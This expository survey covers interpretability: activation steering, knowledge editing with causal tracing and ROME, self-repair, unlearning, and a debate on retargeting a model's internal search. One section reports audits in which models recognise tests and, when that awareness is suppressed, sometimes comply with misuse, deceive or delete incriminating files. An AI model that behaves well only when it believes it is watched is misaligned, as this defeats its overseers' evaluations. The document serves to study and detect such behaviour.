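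### Looking for the least disruptive edit

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to reduce side effects by choosing the edit more carefully. Their method, COAST, starts from an activation h, rescaled to length 1, and a target direction d. It looks for a new activation x, also of length 1, whose reading d·x equals a chosen value. In a space of thousands of dimensions, many activations meet these conditions, and COAST looks for the one that minimises

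(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

If Σ were the average of f fᵀ over all the other meaningful directions f, this would be the average squared change in the readings along those directions. Nobody has a list of them, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from ordinary activations. This penalises changes more along directions where activations are usually large.

Suppose h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the target direction is the first coordinate, and the desired reading is 0.6. A change in the second coordinate carries ten times the penalty of an equal change in the third. The simplest solution, Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), rotates h straight towards the target and gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). COAST would give about (0.6, 0.575, 0.556). It changes the second coordinate by 0.025 instead of 0.12, but changes the third more than Slerp does. The total penalty for these two coordinates falls from 0.17 to about 0.07.

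The practical gains were much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues tested four chat models, counting steering as successful when a model stopped refusing harmful requests and measuring damage as lost accuracy on six general benchmarks. At equal success rates, models steered with COAST were up to 20 percentage points more accurate than models steered by adding a vector in the usual way. But COAST's average success rate was between 0.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher than Slerp's, and its accuracy was between 0.25 points lower and 0.33 points higher. Most of the advantage over ordinary steering therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which Slerp also does. COAST's extra computation slowed the models by at most 4 per cent.

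Nguyen and colleagues report correlations stronger than −0.9 between accuracy and their cost in one model, as evidence that the cost measures real damage. But they obtained the data points by varying steering strength. Stronger steering raises the cost and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of how far an activation has moved would show a similar correlation.

Estimating Σ from ordinary activations can also miss a direction's causal effect on the output. In the tiny network from the discussion of the subspace illusion, the second coordinate is always zero in normal use, but the output changes by 2 for every unit added to it. A penalty based on Σ would be zero for moving along that coordinate, while a penalty based on how strongly later layers respond would be larger for it than for the other two.

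### Steering during audits

Developers test models for misconduct by placing them in invented situations where misconduct would benefit them. A model that recognises the test may behave well during it but differently elsewhere. To check for this, auditors use steering to suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's conduct changes. In this case, steering is meant to affect behaviours other than test recognition, but only by making the model less aware of the test.

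Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such an experiment on 100 invented scenarios. Without steering, the model mentioned that it might be being tested in over 80 per cent of them and never misbehaved. Researchers then steered against 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four each came from a single pair of prompts; one pair contrasted an AI undergoing a simulated test with an AI talking to a user. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios.

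As the main control, Anthropic suppressed ten random sparse-autoencoder features at the same strength. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and no misconduct, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the misconduct. The control is a better match for the ten chosen features than for the four prompt-pair vectors, whose lengths Anthropic did not standardise.

The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 tests of whether the model would sabotage research, misconduct rose from zero to a few per cent. Misconduct stayed at zero in tests involving financial crime, where the model mentioned testing only 10 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly to the same edits. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training improved the model's conduct as well as its recognition of tests.

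Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses this work to argue that researchers can do useful things without a near-complete understanding of a model. In his account, subtracting the activations for one pair of prompts worked and ambitious reverse engineering did not. But the sparse-autoencoder features also worked, and in a separate set of automated audits, one of them was among the two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. He is right that the vectors were easy to find, but it is harder to find out what a usable vector changed.

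Anthropic added further checks in 2026. When steered, Claude Opus 4.6 answered biology questions about as accurately as before, which makes general damage to its abilities less likely. The researchers also looked for awareness that the model did not express. They used an activation oracle, a language model that describes activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each response in a test involving blackmail. Steering almost eliminated expressed awareness but only reduced unexpressed awareness, which remained fairly common. The remaining rate is hard to interpret, because a response counted as aware if the oracle reported awareness for even one of the 50 tokens. If the oracle wrongly did so for 1 per cent of tokens, independently of one another, it would flag 39 per cent of responses from a model with no awareness.

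For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built better control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station." These generally had smaller effects than the vectors for evaluation awareness. Suppressing evaluation awareness in an early version of the model caused a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. In Claude Opus 4.7, however, suppressing awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than in recent earlier models, according to Mythos Preview's review in the system card, quoted in *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card*.

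The need for such checks is growing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic also reported that the effects on behaviour so far were modest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies similar steering to six open models, which outside researchers can examine.

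### Whether only the awareness changed

Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might combine awareness with something like a disposition to behave ethically. The researchers think this is unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, because the prompt pairs did not mention good or bad conduct. But a vector computed as a difference in means can carry properties that the prompts never mention. One of the later vectors for Mythos Preview came from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when observed, so it reflects differences in conduct as well as awareness.

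Steering might also have weakened refusal directly. In the Sonnet 4.5 audits, most of the additional misconduct was compliance with harmful instructions, and in Mythos Preview the largest increase was in cooperation with misuse. Either less awareness of being tested or weaker refusal could produce this pattern. Given Ong and colleagues' results, a low cosine with the refusal direction would not rule out a direct effect on refusal. A third possibility is that steering damaged the model's reasoning. In one Sonnet 4.5 example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without first discussing whether it should. The unsteered model rarely skipped such discussion, even when it misbehaved.

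A more direct test would use the same vector in situations that the model already treats as real. The vector would have little test awareness to remove there, so any change in behaviour must have another cause. If compliance with harmful requests rose from 2 to 8 per cent in recognisable tests and from 2 to 7 per cent in apparently real conversations, most of the increase would probably be a side effect. The financial-crime scenarios come closest to this comparison. The model rarely mentioned testing in them, and steering caused no misconduct. This is mildly reassuring, but the model may have recognised some of those tests without saying so.

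Researchers can also start with a model whose conduct outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are under evaluation. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 30 per cent of cases that don't look like tests and in none that do. If steering removes only the model's awareness of being tested, misconduct in recognisable tests should rise to about 30 per cent. A rise to 12 per cent would suggest that some awareness remained, and a rise to 45 per cent would mean that the steering vector had encouraged misconduct in some other way. Even a result of 30 per cent could come from two errors that cancel out, so researchers would still need to measure any remaining awareness separately and check the vector's effects on refusal, reasoning and moral judgement.

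## Why locating a mechanism does not say where to edit

To change a single fact that a model has learned, an engineer usually rewrites some of its weights and has to choose which ones. Knowing which parts of the network matter for recalling the fact can be a poor guide to this choice, even when that knowledge comes from intervening on the network rather than from correlations.

### Causal tracing and ROME

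*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
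3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activation at one token position and one layer. The model then computes the rest.

If the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring the activation raises it to 0.5, the restoration has recovered half of the lost probability. Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps where information about the answer passes.

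Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

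They used this map to design ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact in the MLP of one middle layer. ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first averages the MLP's internal activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over several texts, which gives the key k. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

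W' = W + (v − W k) uᵀ / (uᵀ k), with u = C⁻¹ k

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W' by k gives exactly v, while any key k₂ for which uᵀ k₂ = 0 keeps its old value. On a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time after the edit. This seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

### Testing the map one fact at a time

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only on averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether an edit to a particular fact works better at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is larger. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

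ROME achieved 99 per cent of the possible increase at layer 6, its default, and over 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Yet tracing placed many of the facts well outside the early-to-middle layers that ROME normally edits. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

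Hase and colleagues then used regressions to predict edit success. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. These figures alone are weak evidence against tracing, because nearly all edits at layers other than the last succeeded. Most of the variance probably came from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain.

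The other, more informative experiments covered five editing tasks and four methods: ROME, MEMIT (its successor, which spreads an edit over several layers), fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The table shows one result for each task.

| Task | Method | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a fact with a false one | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
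| Erase a fact | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Make a known fact more probable | Fine-tuning, one layer | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Make the model answer as it did with noise | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Produce the true answer despite noise | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Across all twenty combinations of task and method, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained by the choice of layer, even where that choice left most of the variance unexplained. The result was the same for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

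The largest gain came from the last task, which Hase and colleagues call fact forcing. It has little practical use but closely resembles causal tracing, because the subject is noisy and the aim is to recover the true answer. Tracing added 2.7 and 3.2 points for the two kinds of fine-tuning, but less than one point for ROME and MEMIT. It added only about one point for fine-tuning when the task was to make a known fact more probable, which has the same target answer but uses a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the noise. When the subject is noisy, an edit has to supply missing information, as restoring an activation does, whereas with a clean prompt it has to change or strengthen information that is already there. Even in fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

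Tracing was still useful in designing ROME, which works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same site on average, mainly in early-to-middle MLPs, in four models of a newer kind that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Results for single facts are less stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

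### Where information passes and where a change works

Tracing and editing are both interventions, so they belong to the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state both a claim's level and the kind of intervention it covers. Restoring an activation tests whether it carries enough information to recover the answer. An editor needs to know whether new information will persist through the later layers and reach every use of the fact without affecting anything else. A model can therefore rely on a component that isn't a good place to edit.

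Suppose a model handles landmarks in three stages. Stage 1 identifies the landmark, stage 2 recalls its city, and stage 3 uses the city to complete a sentence. To answer multiple-choice questions, the model uses the city from stage 2 but skips stage 3. If researchers corrupt the landmark's name and then restore the output of any one stage, the model completes the sentence correctly again, so tracing cannot distinguish the stages.

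An engineer could make the model give Paris as the Space Needle's location by editing stage 1 to identify the Space Needle as the Eiffel Tower, stage 2 to retrieve Paris, or stage 3 to output "Paris" whatever city it receives.

| Stage edited | Answer recovered in tracing | Sentence completion | Multiple choice | Height of the Space Needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Paris | Paris | Wrong |
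| 2 | 100% | Paris | Paris | Correct |
| 3 | 100% | Paris | Seattle | Correct |

All three edits change the completion, but only the edit to stage 2 spreads correctly. The edit to stage 3 overrides stage 2, which still retrieves Seattle. If stage 3 had its own record of where famous landmarks are and used it to correct stage 2, it would override the edit to stage 2, and the completion would not change.

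A component that normally contributes nothing about the Space Needle would have a tracing effect of zero, but an engineer could still edit it to write "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh everything else. Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME works at so many layers because many layers could store a given fact, even though only some do. They did not test this explanation directly, but they found that the best layer to edit depends on the measure of success. Edits to later layers generally did less damage to the model's other knowledge of the subject, while edits to earlier layers did better on most of their other measures.

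### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead about a component's role. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how far the score fell.

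When the researchers ablated an attention layer, the score should have fallen by at least the layer's direct effect, because later layers may also depend on the missing output. It usually fell by less. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the loss.

Suppose component A adds 10 points to an answer's score, and component B adds 7 points only when A is missing. Ablating A lowers the score by 3 points. A third component that adds 4 points and has no backup would look more important than A, although A contributes more than twice as much in normal use. Ablating B alone would have no effect. A is also a poor target for deleting the behaviour, because B would replace most of what A contributes.

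Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction. Some of the repair came from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before producing an output, a model divides its residual stream by roughly the stream's length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

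Self-repair can also come from components that normally work against the one removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated three important heads in the Mary-and-John task and traced 39 per cent of the resulting repair to two heads that normally suppress the answer. Rushing and Nanda still think ablation can identify most of the important components, because a few matter so much more than the rest that partial repair rarely hides them.

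### Successful edits at random locations

The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a mechanism's location, is no safer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined a method that made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, which had been selected using probes. With the original steering vectors, the selected heads did far better than random sets of 16. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edits instead, random sets often did as well as the selected heads, and about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads.

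They then optimised edits to single heads, testing 24 chosen at random. Editing just one head matched the full fine-tuning for five of the 24, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. Edits to the other 19 did less well, so location still mattered for an edit this small, but the probes had not identified the useful locations.

### Harder tests of an edit

Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer to the prompt used to make it. In the three-stage example, all three edits would pass that test. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used more demanding tests and found that locating a mechanism can help. They distinguished the MLP layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract the answer, a distinction much like the one between stages 2 and 3 above. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they took the lookup layers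 to be those where a probe's accuracy rose sharply.

The researchers fine-tuned three models to give the wrong sport for certain athletes, and compared several ways of choosing which weights to update. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20 per cent of the original facts after lookup edits, but up to 63 per cent after edits chosen by causal tracing.

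This is consistent with Hase and colleagues, because causal tracing was a poor guide in both studies. The advantage varied by task. When the edit covered every athlete in a sport, most ways of choosing the weights worked about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the task with selected athletes.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether knowing exactly where a fact is stored would help remove it. They taught two models facts about invented authors while updating only a random tenth of the vectors that MLPs write to the residual stream. They then used four methods to remove the facts, updating either the same tenth or a different one. The trade-off between forgetting these facts and keeping other knowledge was about the same either way, with no statistically significant differences. But they did not test whether retraining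 would bring the facts back, and Guo, Syed and colleagues found a large difference on that test.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *LACUNA*. They planted invented people's personal details in known weights of two models. Existing removal methods barely targeted those weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of them distinguished the right weights from the rest with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. A method that was given the location reached 0.915. After further training on other people's details, models edited with that method leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses, but for numerical details such as phone numbers, the best method without the location was equally resistant. The method given the location also used a different training objective from the others, so its advantage may not come from knowing the location. A fairer comparison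 would apply the same objective to the wrong weights, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues did.

The damage an edit does may also depend on how much the model's representation of the targeted knowledge overlaps with its representations of other knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia so that their representations of biology overlapped to different degrees with those of other subjects. They then removed the biology with three methods that used no information about how the models had been trained. For the same amount of forgetting, two of the methods did about four times as much damage to other knowledge in the model with the most overlap as in the models with the least. The third did 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. The training may have changed more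 than the overlap. If overlap is the cause, even a perfect map of where a model stores a fact would not be enough to predict how much harm an edit there would do.

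## The proposal to retarget a model's internal search

A good edit to one fact leaves the rest of a model's behaviour alone. Replacing the goal that a system plans toward would change its behaviour everywhere, including in situations that nobody has tested. John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, proposed such an edit in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. His argument has four premises:

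1. The model has an internal concept that matches what its designers want it to pursue.
2. The model has an internal search process that finds plans for whatever goal it receives.
3. Researchers can find both the concept and the search.
4. They can make the concept the goal of the search.
5. Therefore, they can make the model pursue what its designers want.

Wentworth states the first two premises as assumptions. The other two describe what he thinks very good tools for examining networks would allow. The argument also needs the unstated premise that the search controls what the model does. If habits or other mechanisms determine most of the model's actions, giving the search a new goal may change little.

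### Inner and outer alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this debate. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well on an objective chosen by programmers. The trained network may or may not be one. Its behaviour doesn't settle this, because a system can reliably produce a result without searching for it, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle.

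If the trained network is an optimiser, its objective can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both objectives score equally well in training, but in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would go to those objects instead of the doors.

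**Inner alignment** is the problem of making the learned objective match the training objective. **Outer alignment** is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth claims that retargeting would completely eliminate the inner alignment problem but leave outer alignment unsolved.

Retargeting would let engineers write a goal into the network directly, so it would no longer matter which goal training had produced. They would still have to choose a goal that captures what they want. Wentworth does not think the basic proposal is robust enough to try on a system far more intelligent than people, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He would prefer a goal under which the system would let people correct it even if the goal were slightly wrong.

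In the maze, an engineer would find the agent's concept of a door and replace the concept of redness with it. But if every door in training was red and nothing else was, the agent may never have needed two separate concepts. The first premise can therefore fail for the same reason the agent learned the wrong goal.

### Reasons to expect a general search

Many readers took "search" to mean generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Wentworth answered them in a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), which defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store finds a free slot in their calendar, then chooses a shop near wherever they will be at that time, rather than comparing thousands of complete trips.

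He expects such a search in trained systems mainly because training favours compact solutions. A solution that uses fewer of a network's parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. A varied environment requires a system to solve many kinds of problem, and one general search can take up less of the network than a separate routine for each. A search is also more useful if it can call itself to solve subproblems, which requires it to accept new goals.

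Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training does not select for internal search, commented on *What's General-Purpose Search* that the post had substantially changed his expectations. But he rejected the argument from compactness. If most parameters were free to vary, he would expect researchers to be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance fell dramatically after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even half the parameters being free would be a lot, and that the free directions may not line up with individual parameters that someone could delete.

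Vendrov also thought that the usefulness of recursive search was relevant only to recurrent networks, not to transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. This limit matters less now that models generate long chains of reasoning and use them as input.

These are arguments about what training should produce. Researchers have found planning in some game-playing networks, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes editing the plans of one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It is harder to know what to look for in a large general model. *Searching for Search* warns that the range of possible search algorithms is much wider than the familiar examples suggest, and that researchers have little idea which kinds networks learn. This is a problem for the third premise even if the second is true.

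Programmers could also build the search themselves. A comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* notes that the proposal would apply to systems with a designed planner and a learned model of the world. Programmers would then know where to insert the goal, but they would still need to find the right concept in the learned model.

### What happens when only the goal changes

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted the second premise. He considered it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. He also argued that training selects strongly for efficiency. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but its success would depend mostly on the heuristics (rules of thumb) that determine which plans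 it considers. If those heuristics suit only the old goal, replacing the goal is not enough to retarget the model.

Wentworth replied that search and heuristics are not alternatives, and gave the example of A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding routes. For each location n, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the number of steps left. The algorithm repeatedly expands the location with the lowest f. If that location is the goal, the search ends. If not, the algorithm adds its neighbours to the list of options.

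Suppose an agent is on square 5 of a row numbered 0 to 10, and its goal is square 10. It estimates the distance from square n to the goal as h(n) = 10 − n, which is exact. Square 6 has f = 1 + 4 = 5 and square 4 has f = 1 + 6 = 7, so the search goes straight to the goal, expanding the six squares from 5 to 10.

An engineer changes the goal to square 0 but leaves the estimate alone. Square 6 still has f = 5 and square 4 has f = 7, so the search goes all the way to square 10 before it expands the squares on the other side, and it expands all 11 squares in total. If the engineer also changes the estimate to h(n) = n, the search expands six again.

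| Goal | Estimate h(n) | Squares expanded, in order | Total | Result with a limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 − n | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 | Finds the goal |
| 0 | 10 − n | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 11 | Stops at square 3 |
| 0 | n | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | Finds the goal |
| 0 | 0 everywhere | 5, then outwards on both sides | 10 or 11 | Fails |

The agent with only its goal edited still finds square 0 if it has enough time, but fails with a limit of eight squares. If it were also built to head for the square with the lowest estimate whenever its search ran out of time, it would walk to square 10, its old goal, even though anyone who inspected its goal would correctly read "0".

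On a line, a bad estimate can at most roughly double the work. The increase is far larger when there are more options. If an agent has three choices at each of ten steps and only one sequence reaches the goal, it expands 11 positions with a perfect estimate but can expand 88,573 with a useless one. An outdated estimate can also produce worse plans. A* guarantees the shortest route only if its estimate is never too high, and the old estimate gives square 0 a distance of 10 when the true distance is now zero. This does no harm on a line, which has only one route, but in a maze the search could return a longer route than necessary.

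### Heuristics for a new goal

Shah used A* to make this same objection. He argued that an engineer would have to change both the goal and the heuristic, and he saw no clear way to find the new heuristic, since heuristics are so specific to their setting and goal. Wentworth answered that a system can generate heuristics automatically. One method, problem relaxation, ignores some of a problem's constraints and uses the easier problem's solution as a guide. For example, the shortest path through a maze without walls is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful estimate of the shortest path's length in the real maze. If the exit moves, the same calculation gives a new estimate.

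In the example with the row of squares, an agent that stored its estimates as a list of 11 numbers would need a new list when its goal changed. An agent that computed them as |n − goal| would need no further edit, because its estimates would change with the goal. Shah's objection therefore applies only to the first agent.

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth also argues that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with little free time can start by looking for an open slot in their calendar, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Limits on time, money and movement restrict most plans, so heuristics based on those limits should still work when the goal changes.

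A newly generated heuristic may still be a bad one. In a maze, an agent that tries to reduce its straight-line distance to the exit can end up in a dead end close to it. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that scoring plans by their distance from the goal can leave a planner stuck even if it predicts the results of its actions perfectly. In its experiments, aiming at nearby targets taken from recorded experience helped planners reach goals they had otherwise missed, and it helped more than searching harder for the final goal. A retargeted system might have no such experience for its new goal.

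### The chess engine

Mark Xu made a related objection using Stockfish, a chess program that combines a search with heuristics specialised for winning. Suppose someone retargeted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. The search would still work, but its way of judging positions would be useless. So would its endgame tables, which record the result of perfect play when few pieces remain. (Taken literally, Xu's new goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another. Keeping as many pawns as possible for as long as possible would make the same point.)

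Xu expects heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so general methods may be unable to compete. Creating equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably require a separate learning process. An AI could have a concept of human values and still be bad at estimating how its actions will affect those values in the long term.

Wentworth accepted that most tasks reward specialised heuristics. But he replied that highly specialised systems would not be generally intelligent, and that most of the extreme risk comes from generally intelligent systems. Stockfish has only had one goal, so its training did not reward learning heuristics for others. A system trained on thousands of kinds of task is a better candidate for retargeting.

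Xu did not think generality solved the problem. People are general too, but they pursue status far more skilfully than they would pursue building large iron cubes. A retargeted AI might be similarly unskilled at pursuing human values and lose out to unedited systems. Another commenter agreed that this could happen but expected less competition, because researchers who could retarget one advanced system could probably retarget all the relevant ones. Those systems would then serve human values inefficiently but well enough.

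This reply makes the proposal depend on who else has advanced AI and whether they would accept a less capable version. It also assumes that a less efficient search would only produce weaker plans, but the model could instead fall back on its old goal, as the agent did when it ran out of time and walked to square 10.

### Replacing only the outermost call

Shah then asked what kind of system Wentworth had in mind. In one kind, the whole system is a search with a single fixed goal. Training would strongly favour filling it with heuristics for that goal. In another, the rest of the system chooses subgoals and passes them to the search. Retargeting the search would then leave the part that chooses the subgoals unchanged.

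Wentworth had in mind something closer to a tool, but with much of the choice of subgoals happening inside the search. For example, a search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle might first use the same process to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Each use of the process is a call, and Wentworth would replace the goal only in the outermost call, which starts all the others.

Suppose an engineer wants the system to go to Denver instead. Changing the destination only in the outermost call lets the search choose new intermediate stops, such as Las Vegas. Changing it in every call would break the search, because the call meant to find a route to Las Vegas would look for a route to Denver again, and the search would never reach a problem small enough to solve.

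Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure, and he saw no very strong reason why the proposal would fail on such a system. But he expected real systems to depend more on what they had learned about particular domains, with search playing a minor role. He was also unsure where in this structure the system's concepts would be.

The structure also makes the third premise harder to satisfy. If one outermost call leads to 50 inner ones, most of the goals a probe could read at any moment would be subgoals. Researchers would have to find the goal that persists while the subgoals change, and show that it generates them. This may not be easy, because the fact-editing result showed that locating a mechanism can be a poor guide to where an edit will work.

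### Could someone retarget a person?

Shah did not think anyone could retarget an adult human's search, even with a full understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it was possible, although the result would be very unlike a normal person. He argued that people can already take on a huge range of goals. For example, one colleague's job had required him to find housing for 13 people with two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. Wentworth conceded that most people rarely use this ability and mostly act from habit.

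The argument resumed in the comments on *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual research plan, which he wrote that year with David Lorell. One critic distinguished between holding a goal for ten minutes and holding it for life. The critic thought that with perhaps a century of research, people might learn to edit someone to work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, but that the person's usual drives, habits and principles would then take over again.

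To test the longer case, the critic imagined a person alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies. An editor wants this person to spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. The person will eventually ask why they are working on it. The editor could try to remove the tendency to ask such questions, but solving a hard problem also requires asking which questions are worth pursuing. The editor could instead implant a false memory of a promised reward, but offering a real one might be simpler.

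A defender replied that people can work out what they would do if they had entirely different goals, and that these plans are not much worse than the ones they make for themselves. The ability to plan seems nearly independent of the goal, at least over short periods. An edit that started this kind of hypothetical reasoning and kept it going would therefore redirect a great deal of the model's ability. The critic agreed about short periods and later became somewhat more optimistic about long ones, provided that the goal was a well-defined research problem and a lot of wasted effort was acceptable.

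Both sides therefore accept that people have a search that can take new goals. They disagree about whether one goal sits above all the others, in a place where an editor could replace it. This disagreement is about the unstated premise that the search controls behaviour. Today's language models also attempt almost any task in a prompt, which shows the same short-term flexibility but doesn't establish that a model has a lasting goal, or that its response to a prompt depends on one.

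### Whether the right concept exists

The first premise is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds learning from the same environment will arrive at largely the same concepts. In the 2025 plan, Wentworth and Lorell illustrate it with a gas in a box. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' motion, so after a short time almost nothing about their starting positions helps to predict what the gas will do, but its energy, volume and number of molecules still do. Any observer, however intelligent, would have reason to use those three quantities.

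Human values are a much harder case. In 2022, Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's internal concepts than "human values". He also expected that researchers would have to build the target from several concepts rather than find it ready-made. A critic of the 2025 plan argued that ideas such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind may not find them natural. The way people's values develop as they learn and reflect may also depend on human minds. Another commenter distinguished whether a system has such concepts from whether anyone can point to them. A more humanlike mind would be more likely to have the concepts, but that would not make it more likely that anyone could point to them.

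Even "user intention" could mean several things. A model that learns from human ratings needs to predict which answers people will rate highly. These are usually the answers people want, but raters make mistakes. In *The Plan* (2023), an earlier edition of his plan, Wentworth quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that raters' errors are systematic, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes the errors. "What the user wants" and "what the user will approve of" agree on almost every example. Researchers who averaged activations over good and bad answers would have the same trouble separating these two concepts as researchers had with harm and refusal.

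### Why a search needs a more accurate concept

Wentworth distinguishes a concept that is approximately right everywhere from one that is usually right but badly wrong in some cases. Only the first is safe to optimise. Suppose U(x) is the true value of plan x, and V(x) is the value that the model's concept gives it, with an error of at most ε for every plan. If u is the truly best plan and v is the plan with the highest V, then

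U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

The chosen plan is therefore within 2ε of the best one, and a small error everywhere causes only a small loss.

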